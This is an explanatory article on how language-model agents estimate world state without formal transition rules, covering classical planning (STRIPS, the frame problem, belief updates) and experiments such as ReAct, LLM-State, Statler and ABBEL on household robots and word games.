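# How language-model agents keep track of the world without a formal model of it

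## What it means to track a world without rules for how it changes

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, one after another, to complete a task. The model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns events in the environment into text, keeps any notes the design calls for, and carries out the actions the model chooses. Such agents edit code, browse websites, play video games and direct household robots. In all of these settings, the right next action depends on what earlier actions have changed, such as which files exist or what the robot is holding.

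Since about 1970, planning programs have used written rules to keep track of changes in the world. Many language-model agents have no such rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes many of today's agents as going straight from each observation to the next action, with no explicit account of how the environment works. Such an agent has to work out the current state of the world from the record of its past actions and observations.

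### One step in a kitchen

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated household that an agent can work in purely through text, and researchers still test agents in it. A game opens with a sentence listing the furniture in the room, then a task such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge. The agent's instructions can contain very little detail. The prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten skills, among them "go to", "take", "open" and "heat", and the model must answer with one of them. The list gives each verb and the objects it takes, but the model must work out what has to be true before "heat" can succeed and what "heat" changes.

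Suppose the model outputs "go to fridge 1". The harness passes this to the simulator, which returns a sentence saying that the agent has arrived and the fridge is closed. The model then outputs "open fridge 1", and the simulator returns a sentence saying that the fridge is open and has an apple in it. This is a closed loop, in which the agent acts, sees the result, and uses it to choose the next action. If the agent had fixed its whole plan at the start, it would have had to guess where the apple was.

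The world state is everything about the environment at a given moment that matters to the task. Here that means where the agent and the apple are, whether the fridge is open, whether the apple is hot and whether the agent's hand is free. A transition model is a formal rule that takes the current world state and an action and gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. Researchers write it T(s′|s,a), where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides the rule into whether an action can happen in a given state and how the world changes if it does. A precondition is what must be true for an action to succeed. For example, the fridge must be open before the agent can take the apple out. An effect is what the action changes.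 After the agent takes the apple out, the apple is in the agent's hand and no longer in the fridge.

The agent can't see most of this state most of the time. In ALFWorld, each observation covers only the result of the last action and the agent's current location. This is called partial observability, and *StateAct* (2024) lists it, along with the length of the tasks, among the household's main features. Once the agent has carried the apple to the microwave, the observations no longer mention the fridge door, but it is still open, and that will matter when the agent comes back.

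In a real home, the agent also starts without a complete list of objects, properties or action rules. *LLM-State* (Chen, Xiao and Hsu, 2023) sets this open-world condition for its household robot.

### How a planner updates its picture

For contrast, take a program that does have the rules. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planner for a robot that moved about and rearranged boxes. The program holds its picture of the world as a set of logical statements. Each action has a formal description with a name, a precondition and effects, and the effects come as two lists. The add list holds statements that become true. The delete list holds statements that the program can no longer count on. To apply an action, the program checks the precondition against the present set, strikes out what the delete list names and puts in what the add list names:

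s′ = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a)

This example starts with five statements: the robot is at the fridge, the fridge is closed, the apple is in the fridge, the hand is empty, and a mug is on the table. Two actions follow.

| Action | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | Robot at fridge, fridge closed | Fridge closed | Fridge open |
| Take the apple | Robot at fridge, fridge open, apple in fridge, hand empty | Apple in fridge, hand empty | Robot holds apple |

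Afterwards the robot is still at the fridge, the fridge is open, the robot holds the apple and the mug is on the table. The mug stays where it was because it appears in neither delete list.

Nilsson and Fikes preferred to delete too much rather than too little. They accepted that their rule sometimes deletes a statement that is still true, because this keeps a consistent description consistent. They also separated the operator, which changes the description, from the routine that moves the robot. Planning uses only operators. If a wheel slips when the robot later carries out the plan, the description will be wrong, and the error can't be found just by adding and deleting statements.

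*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) defines the Planning Domain Definition Language, a common syntax for rules of this sort. One part of a PDDL model gives the types of action with their preconditions and effects, and another gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. A negated effect deletes a fact from the state.

ALFWorld simulates a household in PDDL, so it has an exact transition model, but the agent sees only sentences. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, a player stands beside a closed microwave with a mug inside. When the player opens the microwave, the engine replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave), and a text generator fills in a sentence template for the agent to read.

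### What stays the same, what gets in the way, what follows

Anyone who tries to write such rules for more than a toy kitchen runs into difficulties that logicians have studied since the late 1960s.

The frame problem concerns what stays the same after an action. An early planner by Cordell Green needed a special axiom stating that objects stay put when the robot moves, and after every move it might have to prove again that a given box was still in its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example. One rule gives an object a new colour when someone paints it, and another gives it a new position when someone moves it. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, logic alone does not imply that it is still blue, since neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. Extra statements called frame axioms can specify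 what each action leaves unchanged, but the designer needs one for nearly every pair of action and property. A kitchen with 20 actions and 100 properties would need close to 2,000.

The usual remedy is a default called the common-sense law of inertia, which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. STRIPS builds in this default by carrying over any statement that isn't on an action's lists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved, but that doesn't settle when the default is safe to use. The encyclopedia's entry *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a $20 bill, which will still be in a wallet after a walk to the store but may not still be on the counter if its owner leaves it there.

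The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. When a person walks into a room, their shirt comes too, though nobody would list that as an effect of walking. Undoing one lock on a two-lock suitcase opens it only if the other lock is already undone. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, a spoon resting in the cup moves with it. A common programming shortcut, the "sleeping dog" strategy, updates only the facts that an action plainly affects, so it would miss that the spoon has moved. STRIPS offers a partial solution. If it has derived from the positions of two boxes that they are side by side, it drops that conclusion when either position changes. This removes outdated conclusions, but it does not give the spoon's new location unless someone has also written a rule that contents move with their container.

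The qualification problem concerns what could prevent an action from working. John McCarthy's example was the rule that turning the ignition key starts the car. The rule fails if the battery is flat, the tank is empty, or someone has removed the engine, and the list of exceptions has no natural end. The encyclopedia's article on logic also objects that standard formalisms treat an action with unmet preconditions as one whose effects are not guaranteed, and so do not distinguish actions an agent cannot attempt from those it can attempt with a poor chance of success.

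ALFWorld's feedback is ambiguous in the same way. The reply "Nothing happens" follows both failed actions and actions that change nothing. An agent may get it for trying to put an apple in a closed fridge or for getting the apple's name wrong. Shridhar and colleagues noticed that an agent that always picks its most probable action tends to repeat the mistake after this reply, because the reply has no useful content. To address this, they had the agent try alternative wordings.

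With a language model, the designer does not have to write frame axioms, but the agent must determine at each step whether the fridge is still open and whether the spoon moved with the cup. Where there is no rule for this, the model infers the answer from the text.

### Keeping odds on what is out of sight

A STRIPS planner deals in certainties. Where actions can misfire and sensors can err, the standard tool is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible world states given the interaction history, which is the full record of the agent's actions and observations so far. The framework around it bears the name partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It needs the transition model T and also a sensor model O(o|s′,a), the probability of getting observation o if action a has led to state s′. With both in hand, the agent turns its old belief b into a new belief b′:

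b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′,a) Σₛ T(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of s′. For every state s that the world might have been in, it multiplies the probability of s by the probability that the action led from s to s′. The factor O then gives more weight to the states that were more likely to produce the actual sensor reading. The sign ∝ means that you still need to divide the results by their total so that they add up to one.

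A robot pushes a door that is certainly open. The push latches the door with probability 0.9, so the prediction is 0.9 for closed and 0.1 for open. The robot's sensor reports "closed" with probability 0.95 if the door is closed and 0.2 if it is open. Now it reports "closed". Multiplying the probability of that report by the prediction gives 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 for closed and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for open. These add up to 0.875, so the new belief in "closed" is 0.855/0.875, or about 0.977.

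Had the sensor reported "open", the same arithmetic would have given a probability of 0.045/0.125, or 0.36, that the door was closed. The robot should then be in doubt, because the push usually works and the sensor is usually right, but the evidence from the two conflicts. A second "closed" reading after the first would raise the probability from 0.977 to about 0.995, provided that the sensor's errors are independent and the door has not moved between readings. The assumption that the door has not moved is the law of inertia again, this time as an entry in T.

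The method is exact but takes a lot of computation. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen make more than a million possible states, and the formula requires a probability for each. An agent can't use the method in an open world, because nobody has T or O and nobody can list the states.

### What a language model has in place of the formula

In place of T, the model has general knowledge learned from text. People write about a world with stable regularities, and Hu and Shu (2023) note in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* that models trained on this writing pick up much of the world's causal structure from phrases as plain as "a bottle is pushed, water pours out". Xie and colleagues reported that by 2024, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably answer questions about what must be true before an everyday action and what the action is for. They warned that a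 plausible answer about what happens when a cyclist brakes is not evidence that the model understands braking, and that unfamiliar combinations of events reveal whether it does.

They also observed, more importantly for tracking, that GPT-4 had knowledge of preconditions and effects but did not necessarily apply it when writing out a plan. Hu and Shu describe a similar problem in a block-stacking puzzle. A model asked to reason step by step typically lists the moves without describing the arrangement of blocks after each one, and often arrives at a plan that passes through impossible states. Current models are far stronger, but the distinction between having knowledge and applying it is still useful, because an agent that knows nobody can put an apple into a closed fridge may still fail to register that a particular fridge is closed.

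In place of O, the agent has a sentence such as "the door is closed", with no error rate attached. In ALFWorld's text game, the engine composes the sentence from the true state, so it is correct. In the version with images, an object detector fills in the same kind of template, and it can miss or misname things. Shridhar and colleagues' agent finished 10 percent of tasks in unfamiliar rooms when it relied on the detector and an ordinary movement controller, and 26 percent when they gave it perfect versions of both. Some of that difference must come from false sentences, which the agent could not have recognized from their wording, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of clumsy movement. Hu and Shu stress that text also leaves out context. "The door is closed" does not specify which door is meant, at what time it was closed, or whether someone latched it or only pushed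 it shut.

The name for working out the present state by having a model read and reason over such text, without a formal rule, is language inference. The basic design for doing it in a loop is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write what the agent has to go on at step t as

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

which is the interaction history: every observation and every action in order. The model chooses its next action from cₜ. A POMDP agent computes its belief from a starting belief and the same record, so what a language-model agent lacks is the computation, and the model's reading has to do duty for it.

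ReAct adds thoughts, which are pieces of text that the model writes for itself between actions. A thought joins the context, where later steps can use it, but it doesn't change the environment or produce an observation. In a household task, a thought might break the goal into parts, note that a part is done, or suggest where people usually keep a lamp.

Yao and colleagues tested this with PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, on 134 ALFWorld games in unseen rooms. With the best of six ReAct prompts, the model finished 71 percent of the games. When the thoughts were removed from the same example games, its best result was 45 percent, and it failed to break goals down properly or lost track of the current state. In a third variant, the thoughts mostly restated the state of the environment and what remained to be done, and the best result was 53 percent. On these figures, keeping track of the state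 and the remaining steps accounts for the smaller part of the gain, and the rest seems to come from better planning and better guesses about where things are.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) challenges even that reading. It attributes ReAct's results to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions or to what the thoughts contain. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms is enough to make the method perform worse. If this is right, ReAct's scores are poor evidence that the thoughts keep track of anything, however widely its loop is used.

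### Where the estimate lives

An agent's state estimate is whatever it takes the world state to be, written down or not. An estimate in words can only approximate a belief state. "The apple is probably in the fridge" expresses some doubt, but it does not give the fridge, the counter, the table and the sink probabilities that add up to one. State fidelity is the degree to which the estimate agrees with the true world state, and state drift is a lasting gap between the two. An agent has drifted if it acts for thirty steps as if an open fridge were closed, but not if it misreads one sentence and corrects itself at the next step.

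An agent's estimate of the world's current state can stay implicit in its history. If the agent opened a fridge earlier, the history records that action but doesn't state that the fridge is still open. Each time this matters, the model has to find the action and check that nothing since has undone it. Because the history keeps what the environment reported, a misreading at one step need not carry over to the next. But the history grows with every step, and because the estimate is never written down, people can only infer it from what the agent does. Yao and colleagues show an agent without written thoughts that failed to work out from its history that a sink basin held no pepper shaker, and kept issuing actions that could not work.

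Written notes make the agent's estimate of the world explicit. Some of ReAct's thoughts are loose notes, *StateAct* makes state-tracking a regular part of the prompt, and *LLM-State* keeps a list of objects with their attributes. Xie and colleagues use an update that amounts to STRIPS in plain English. It adds the action's effects to the description and deletes whatever contradicts them. GPT-4 decides what counts as a contradiction, whereas STRIPS would match symbols. Notes are shorter than the history, and a person can check them. But a false line stays in the notes, and the model treats it as fact at every later step.

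A separate program can also hold the estimate, storing the state as data and updating it with code. According to Li and colleagues, free-form language is easy for a model to produce but does little to keep a description consistent or complete, while a fixed schema of objects and relations is easier to verify, and executable code enforces its constraints. However, someone has to supply the rules for how the state changes, and an open world does not come with them. Researchers can train a model to predict transitions or have one write them as code. In ALFWorld, trained predictors get about 99 percent of single steps right. If errors were independent, a predictor with that accuracy would get through a fifty-step task without an error only about 60 percent of the time.

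## A household robot that writes down what it infers

LLM-State is an early, clear example of an agent that keeps its state estimate in words. Chen and colleagues built it for a household robot that gets instructions such as "make toast" and has no rules for what its actions do. GPT-4 reads the record of what the robot has done and writes notes on where things are and what condition they are in. The results are dated because they come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models are far stronger. The design is still worth studying, partly because it re-estimates the whole state at every update, a choice that later experiments help to evaluate.

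### What the robot has to work with

The robot has nine actions: move, pick up, place in, place on, open, close, switch on, switch off and wait. Under the open-world condition, GPT-4 gets only the names of these actions, which it may apply to any object, and it learns what the house contains as the robot enters rooms and opens containers. At each step, the harness supplies the names and positions of the visible objects, the current room and whatever the robot is holding. After each action, it indicates only whether the action succeeded.

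Chen and colleagues also assume a perfect object detector and reliable motor skills, so the detector never misidentifies an object, and an action fails only when the state of the world prevents it. GPT-4 still has to infer facts that no detector reports, such as whether the milk is hot, and guess rules that nobody has written down.

### Three prompts for one model

GPT-4 does three jobs, each with its own prompt. It first chooses which objects are relevant to the instruction. A bathroom and a bedroom together can produce a list of more than forty objects. If the instruction is to switch off all the lights, GPT-4 picks out two light switches. Objects can be added to the list of relevant objects later, but none are removed.

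The second job is to estimate the condition of those objects. The prompt lists their names with blank entries, followed by every action so far and its result. GPT-4 writes a short paragraph summarizing what happened and suggesting reasons for any failures. Then it fills in the entries with free-form labels such as "closed", "in_hand" or "not_graspable". If the robot has put milk in the microwave and switched it on, GPT-4 can note that the milk is hot, although no sensor measures its temperature. Without that note, the robot might heat the milk again.

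The third job is planning. GPT-4 gets the notes, the raw list of actions and results, the current observation and the goal, and writes a plan of fewer than twenty actions. The robot follows the plan until an action fails or the plan runs out, and then GPT-4 estimates the state again.

In an example in the paper's appendix, GPT-4 does all three jobs on the light-switch task. The robot has switched off the bathroom light, moved to the bedroom, and then tried and failed to switch off the bathroom light again. GPT-4 correctly notes that the bathroom light is off. It attributes the failure to the robot being in the wrong room, though the light already being off would also explain it. Though it has noted that the light is off, GPT-4 then writes an eleven-step plan that ends with the robot returning to the bathroom to switch it off.

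### What a failed action reveals

In one of the paper's examples, the robot puts a slice of bread in a toaster, picks up a second slice, tries to put that in too, and fails. GPT-4 writes that the first slice is in the toaster, the second is in the robot's hand, and the toaster may take only one slice at a time. In STRIPS terms, it has proposed a missing precondition for "place in", that the toaster must be empty. Most real toasters take two slices, so this guess came from the failure and not from common sense alone. If the guess is right, the robot needs to take the first slice out next, which would also test the guess.

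The free-text paragraph seems to help with this kind of inference. In another example, the robot fails to put a knife in a kitchen cabinet. When GPT-4 fills in the entries without first writing the paragraph, it leaves the cabinet's entry blank. When it writes the paragraph first, it suggests that the cabinet may not be open and then enters "closed".

The agent can't identify the cause of a failure from a single bit that records whether the action succeeded. If an action works exactly when all its preconditions hold, a success confirms all of them, but a failure shows only that at least one was false. When the robot opens a microwave, the agent can conclude that the robot was close enough and had a free hand, and that the door was shut. If the attempt fails, any of these conditions could have been false. The inference from failure also assumes reliable motor skills, because a gripper that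 sometimes slips can make an action fail even when every precondition holds.

The microwave example comes from a trial with a real one-armed Fetch robot in a four-room home. The task was to heat some food from the fridge and bring it to the sofa. The robot found a hamburger in the fridge, carried it to the microwave and failed to open the door. GPT-4 recorded in its notes that the food was in the robot's hand. It then planned to put the food on the counter, open the microwave and carry on, and the robot delivered the heated food to the sofa. With LLM-State, the robot completed the task in all three trials, taking 21 steps on average. The rival method ProgPrompt and a version of LLM-State without the notes each failed all three.

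Chen and colleagues say the note that the food was in the robot's hand let GPT-4 connect the failure with the earlier pickup. But their setup includes held objects in the input at every step, so a planner without notes should have had that information too. Their published prompts, which come from the simulation, even include a rule that the robot has two hands and can't open things when both are full. The notes probably helped by making GPT-4 write down a cause for the failure before it planned again.

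### Results in simulated homes

The larger test used VirtualHome, a household simulator. Chen and colleagues ran 15 tasks on five house maps, for 75 runs per method. Eight tasks were simple, needing fewer than 30 steps, and seven were hard. The robot could see everything in its current room except what was inside closed containers.

They compared LLM-State with two earlier methods. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adds feedback to the planner's prompt as text: whether the last action worked, which objects are in view, and sometimes a person's answer to a question. The planner reads this growing transcript and usually has no separate record of the state. One variant kept something like a record, a list of the sub-goals achieved so far. In a simulated task of putting blocks in matching bowls, that variant succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a variant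 with success reports and 56 percent for one with only object names.

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) has the model write its plan as a Python program with built-in checks. Before putting salmon in the microwave, the program checks that the microwave is open and opens it if it isn't. The model therefore has to anticipate the precondition, whereas LLM-State can infer it after a failure. Something also has to evaluate each check. In the original simulated tests, a language model did this by reading the simulator's own data about the object. The checks raised GPT-3's success rate from 28 to 34 percent. Singh and colleagues left the checks out of their trials on a physical robot because of real-world uncertainty.

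| Method | Simple tasks completed (of 40) | Hard tasks completed (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Monologue, with a shortened history | 26 | 0 |
| ProgPrompt, with replanning added | 34 | 0 |
| LLM-State without any notes | 34 | 3 |
| LLM-State without the free-text summary | 37 | 5 |
| LLM-State without the object entries | 38 | 22 or 23 |
| LLM-State in full | 37 | 27 |

LLM-State succeeded in 27 of 35 hard runs, or 77.14 percent. The paper reports 8.71 percent for the version without notes, but its task-by-task counts add up to 3 of 35, which is 8.57 percent. It also reports 64.86 percent for the version without object entries, which doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 35, since 22 would be 62.86 percent and 23 would be 65.71 percent.

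The free-text summary accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the success rate on hard tasks falls to 14.29 percent. The object entries look much more like a planner's state, yet removing them results in only four or five fewer successful runs, a difference that chance could easily produce. Because the summary both retells the history and explains failures, removing it can't show which matters more.

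The notes also made no difference on heating milk, the task that best fits the argument for them. The robot succeeded in four of five homes both with and without them. But with notes, it made six slices of toast in four homes and put a toothbrush and face cream in the bathroom cabinet in four, while without notes it did neither in any home. These tasks involve repeating nearly identical actions or getting into closed containers, so a planner that loses track of what it has done has many chances to go wrong.

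Thirty-five runs are enough to show that 27 successes reflect a real improvement over three, but too few to establish the success rate precisely. A standard 95 percent interval around 77 percent runs from about 61 to 88 percent. The real uncertainty is wider, because the runs share five houses and three of the seven hard tasks involve toast. The real-robot result is even weaker evidence, because a robot that completes a task half the time will, on average, succeed three times in a row in one of every eight sets of three trials.

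The comparison with Inner Monologue also depends partly on how much text GPT-4 could take in. On long tasks, Inner Monologue's transcript often exceeded the limit, so Chen and colleagues kept only a window of it. Current models accept much longer inputs, so Inner Monologue might now do far better.

### What the success signal gives away

LLM-State has no transition model, but it gets feedback from the simulator's. The simulator applies exact rules to the true state to determine whether an action succeeds, so the agent can learn something about those rules from each attempt. For example, the robot can try to open a door and learn for certain whether it opened.

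In the real home, a human monitor could refuse a command that lay outside the robot's trained skills or broke real-world rules, and the action then returned "Fail". So the failure at the microwave may have come from a monitor who already knew that the robot couldn't open the door with its hand full. Chen and colleagues suggest that software for detecting unfamiliar situations could replace the monitor, but they didn't test this.

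A robot without such a signal has to judge success for itself. If its gripper misses the food but the harness reports success, the robot will write in its notes that it is holding the food. Rereading the record won't correct the notes, because the record is wrong too.

### Starting again or updating the last estimate

Each time LLM-State updates its notes, it works from the complete list of past actions. With ŝ for the estimate, k for the names of the relevant objects, h for all actions so far with their results, and o for the current observation, the update is

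ŝₜ = C(kₜ, hₜ, oₜ)

where C stands for GPT-4 with the estimation prompt. The names carry over from one update to the next, but GPT-4 fills in the attributes afresh. The alternative is to keep the last estimate and change only what the latest action affects:

ŝₜ = U(ŝₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where U is the model's update and aₜ₋₁ is the latest action. STRIPS works this way, and so does the exact belief update. For an exact belief state, carrying the estimate forward loses nothing, since the probabilities already contain everything in the history that bears on what happens next. Notes in words come with no such guarantee. If the model leaves out a detail, later updates can't recover it from the notes.

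Chen and colleagues started each estimate from step 0 so that a mistake in one would not pass into the next. Small errors build up in notes carried from one update to the next, just as they do in a trained predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. If each update has a 1 percent chance of adding a lasting error, the chance that the notes are error-free after 100 updates is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

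Re-reading avoids this buildup but takes more work. Over 100 steps, an agent that re-reads its whole history after every step reads 5,050 step records in total, while an agent that carries its notes forward reads 100. LLM-State updates only when an action fails or a plan ends, so it reads fewer than 5,050. If that happened every five steps, it would read 1,050.

Re-reading can also produce errors. In this example the carried notes contain an error after 100 steps with probability 63 percent, so re-reading is more reliable only if the model misreads a 100-step record less often than that. The model may also misread the same ambiguous entry in the same way every time. Errors in carried notes, meanwhile, don't always last. If each step after an error has a 10 percent chance of correcting it, the chance that the notes are wrong levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9 percent. The robot can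 correct an error about an object's location by looking again, but a false note that the milk is hot could last for the whole task.

*Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) carries an estimate of the world's state from one step to the next. One prompted model, the reader, uses the stored state to write code for the robot. Another, the writer, produces a new state from the stored one and the latest command. In one test, the robot can't see which blocks are dirty, and a clean block becomes dirty when it touches a dirty one. If the robot puts a dirty cyan block on a clean yellow block, the writer has to record the cyan block's new position and also change the yellow block to "dirty". The change to the yellow block is the kind of indirect effect that makes the ramification problem hard.

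Yoneda and colleagues compared their system, which carried its notes forward, with one baseline that worked out all the intermediate states from the initial state and the past actions at every step. Their system completed 50 percent of episodes in a block-moving test, 40 percent in a dirty-block test and 55 percent in a test about weights, with 20 episodes in each test. The baseline completed 25 percent, none and 30 percent, but the zero is a poor measure of the method because the baseline's prompt often exceeded the model's input limit in that test. Because Yoneda and colleagues' system carried its notes forward, its mistakes could also persist. It sometimes marked a block as dirty because another block, clean or not, had been placed on top of it, and the robot had no way to see the error.

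More recent evidence favors keeping the record of past sightings. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates a robot that has to find objects in homes where one resident falls ill, recovers and, in longer runs, falls ill again. Some versions had a language model revise written notes every night. Others could read the list of past sightings of the object. Over 2,480 questions for each method, the two versions that used only notes chose the right room first 76 and 77 percent of the time. A model that read the sightings and kept no notes did so 85.2 percent of the time, and adding notes to the sightings raised this only to 85.6 percent, a difference well within the noise.

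A simple program that listed the rooms where an object had been, most recent first, scored 82.1 percent. Part of its lead over the notes came from updating after every room it checked. When it updated only at night, like the notes, it did no better than the stronger of the two note-only versions.

The difference was clearer when the illness came back, although only three simulated households went through this test. For the model that read only the sightings, accuracy on objects that changed rooms fell by 47 points on the first day of the first illness and by 25 on the first day of the second. For one of the note-only versions, it fell by 51 points and then 48. In the ten-household test, the models' notes recorded where objects had gone during the illness, but none of them mentioned that anyone was sick. Wang and Srivastava then told a model the cause, and it used the information correctly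 at first, but in seven of eight runs a later revision deleted it.

The two experiments disagree partly because models can now read much more text, but the tasks also differ. To know whether a block is dirty, an agent has to follow a chain of contacts, so carrying notes forward saves it from working through the whole chain again. To find a glass, it needs a few past sightings but can't tell in advance which ones will matter, so keeping the record works better.

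An agent can also write down its state while keeping its full history in the prompt. In *StateAct*, the model writes its goal, location, inventory and the places it has visited at every step. On ALFWorld, GPT-3.5's state lines agreed with a rule-based check 88 percent of the time. These facts are easy to track, though, and the benefit of writing them down varied. With GPT-3.5, removing the state lines raised the average number of steps per task from 19.1 to 22.5. Across five open models, adding state lines to ReAct left the average ALFWorld success rate at 58 percent, while adding a reminder of the goal raised it to 65 percent. Agents that write notes may seem to track state better partly because the notes keep the goal in view.

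Designers of agents that carry notes forward can improve the notes in other ways, such as using reinforcement learning to train the model to write them or checking them for contradictions.

### What later robots do differently

Several systems from 2026 keep a written state but change what goes into it. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) stores less. Its household planner is told which object the robot is holding, which objects the robot can see now and the names of objects it has seen before, and is given a log of actions marked 1 for success or 0 for failure. The system keeps no list of attributes, so the planner has to infer that an apple is hot from a successful "heat" action in the log.

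*STEP* (2026) criticizes LLM-State's natural-language notes as too vague to describe a robot's workspace. It instead has a model fill in a structured data record, so that a program can calculate how far the current state is from the goal. However, a property with no place in the record's fixed structure may go unrecorded.

Neither change shows how far to trust an entry. *LLM-State* writes "hot" in the same format whether GPT-4 inferred it from a successful action or guessed it. *WorldLines* (2026) uses fixed rules to label each tracked fact as fresh, stale, uncertain or contradicted. If the robot sees a laptop on a table and someone later enters the room while the robot is elsewhere, the laptop's location can become "uncertain". *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026) returns to a belief state and uses a language model's common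 sense to shape it, for example by giving a higher probability to places where an object is usually kept. In simulation, this cut planning and execution time by an average of 62.7 percent compared with a baseline without that knowledge.

Anxing Xiao and David Hsu, two of LLM-State's creators, also worked on a successor that treats the model's inferences as guesses to test. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose facts the robot needs, such as "there may be a plate in the fridge". Each guess is marked unknown until the robot checks it, then true or false. The planner heavily penalizes actions that rely on unchecked guesses, which encourages the robot to check first. Xiao and colleagues use these three values instead of probabilities because, they say, models don't yet give reliable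 probabilities for their guesses.

The robot is again a one-armed Fetch, and one of its tasks is to serve a heated chicken burger. This time the written rules require an empty hand for opening anything, a precondition that the 2023 robot encountered at the microwave, so the robot opens the microwave before fetching the burger. The language model now guesses what the rules leave out, such as where the burger is or which switch controls the living-room light. In the light task, the robot pressed one switch, went to the living room, found the light still on, and went back to try the other.

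In both simulated and real homes, planners that treated guesses as uncertain did better than planners that took them as fact. The real-home test covered only five tasks, with three trials of each. Xiao and colleagues retried failed movements until they worked and reset the scene by hand when, for example, the robot dropped something. They wanted to test the planning separately from the robot's physical skill, so the results don't show how often the robot would finish its chores without help.

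The checks can fail as well. To confirm that a burger is chicken, the robot holds it in front of its camera and a vision-language model examines the images. If the gripper covers the front of the package, the model may mistake a fish burger for a chicken one. The system then records the guess as confirmed, and the robot heats and serves the wrong burger.

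## Acting from a written belief in place of the full history

LLM-State could recover from a bad note because GPT-4 reread the complete list of actions at the next update. Several later agents keep no such list. Once the model has updated a short text with an observation, the harness deletes the observation, and the model chooses its next actions from the text. The model then has less to read, but anything the text leaves out is lost. Their designers often call the text a belief state, but unlike an exact belief state, it isn't guaranteed to keep everything that matters.

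### Two calls for every step

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, built a simple version. Their agent calls the model twice at each step. In the first call, the model sees the task instructions, its old belief, its last action and the environment's reply, and it writes a new belief. In the second, it sees only the instructions and the new belief, and it picks an action. With π for the model, I for the instructions and oₜ for the reply to the last action, the two calls are

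bₜ ~ π(· | I, bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | I, bₜ)

The sign ~ means the model samples its output. One version of the first call's prompt tells the model not to write about future actions, which keeps plans out of the belief.

One of their examples comes from Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses at a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The secret word was GUARD. DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, had a belief that ruled out C, O, N and Y and placed an R somewhere other than second. The model guessed STARE. The feedback showed that S, T and E are not in the word and that A and R are in the right places. R1's new belief listed seven excluded letters and placed A third and R fourth.

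The new text doesn't mention STARE or any other guess. This does little harm in Wordle, because the best next guess depends on which letters are still possible in each place, and the harness supplies the number of guesses left.

### How an error spreads

Lidayan and colleagues had R1, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro act from a written belief instead of the full history in five settings: Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, Twenty Questions, a city-guessing game, and a customer-service task in which the agent has to diagnose a faulty product. Each setting had 40 instances. Compared with the same model reading its full history, success fell by as much as 50 percent for V3, 58 percent for R1 and 17 percent for Gemini, depending on the game. The models were also tested writing beliefs while keeping the history. Where the gap was large, this usually worked better than the belief alone, so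 most of the drop came from deleting the history, not from the extra writing.

The errors were most common in Wordle and Mastermind, where each update takes careful reasoning. In one Mastermind game, the secret code was 4518, and R1's belief allowed twelve codes, all starting with 4 and 5. R1 guessed 4517. The feedback was that three digits were right and in place, and that the fourth was not in the code. Three of the twelve codes fit that feedback: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1 wrongly inferred that the 7 had to be last, based on a partial match from an earlier guess it had never made. Its new belief put 1 and 8 among the excluded digits and listed only 4527 and 4537, leaving out the true code.

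Suppose R1 tries 4527 next. The reply will be that two digits are right, which fits neither code on its list, so R1 can infer that its belief is wrong. But it can't identify the mistake, because it no longer has the earlier replies and the belief lists 1 and 8 as excluded in the same way as the digits that R1 excluded correctly. Lidayan and colleagues found that models correct themselves when a reply contradicts the belief, but may not have enough turns left to recover. A model with the full history can catch the error sooner and work out the right answer again from all the replies.

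A longer belief would be safer but would save less. By the twentieth step, beliefs averaged 21 percent of the history's length for V3, 27 percent for R1 and 52 percent for Gemini. In Twenty Questions and the city game, Gemini's beliefs were longer than the history because Gemini copied every answer and added its own analysis.

In one game of Twenty Questions the answer was "waistcoat", and after 15 questions neither R1 nor Gemini was close. R1's written belief was a dense paragraph describing a strapless bridal top. Gemini's was a list of 15 numbered facts describing a formal shirt, including the false one that it has short sleeves. A reader can find that error in the list and see that the search went wrong there. R1's paragraph mixes the answers it received with its own inferences, so a reader can't tell which caused the mistake.

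When R1 had only the written belief, it used 62 percent fewer reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to choose an action, in the settings where it succeeded about as often as with the full history. When it had both the belief and the history, it often ignored the belief and worked everything out from the beginning.

### Training the model to write better beliefs

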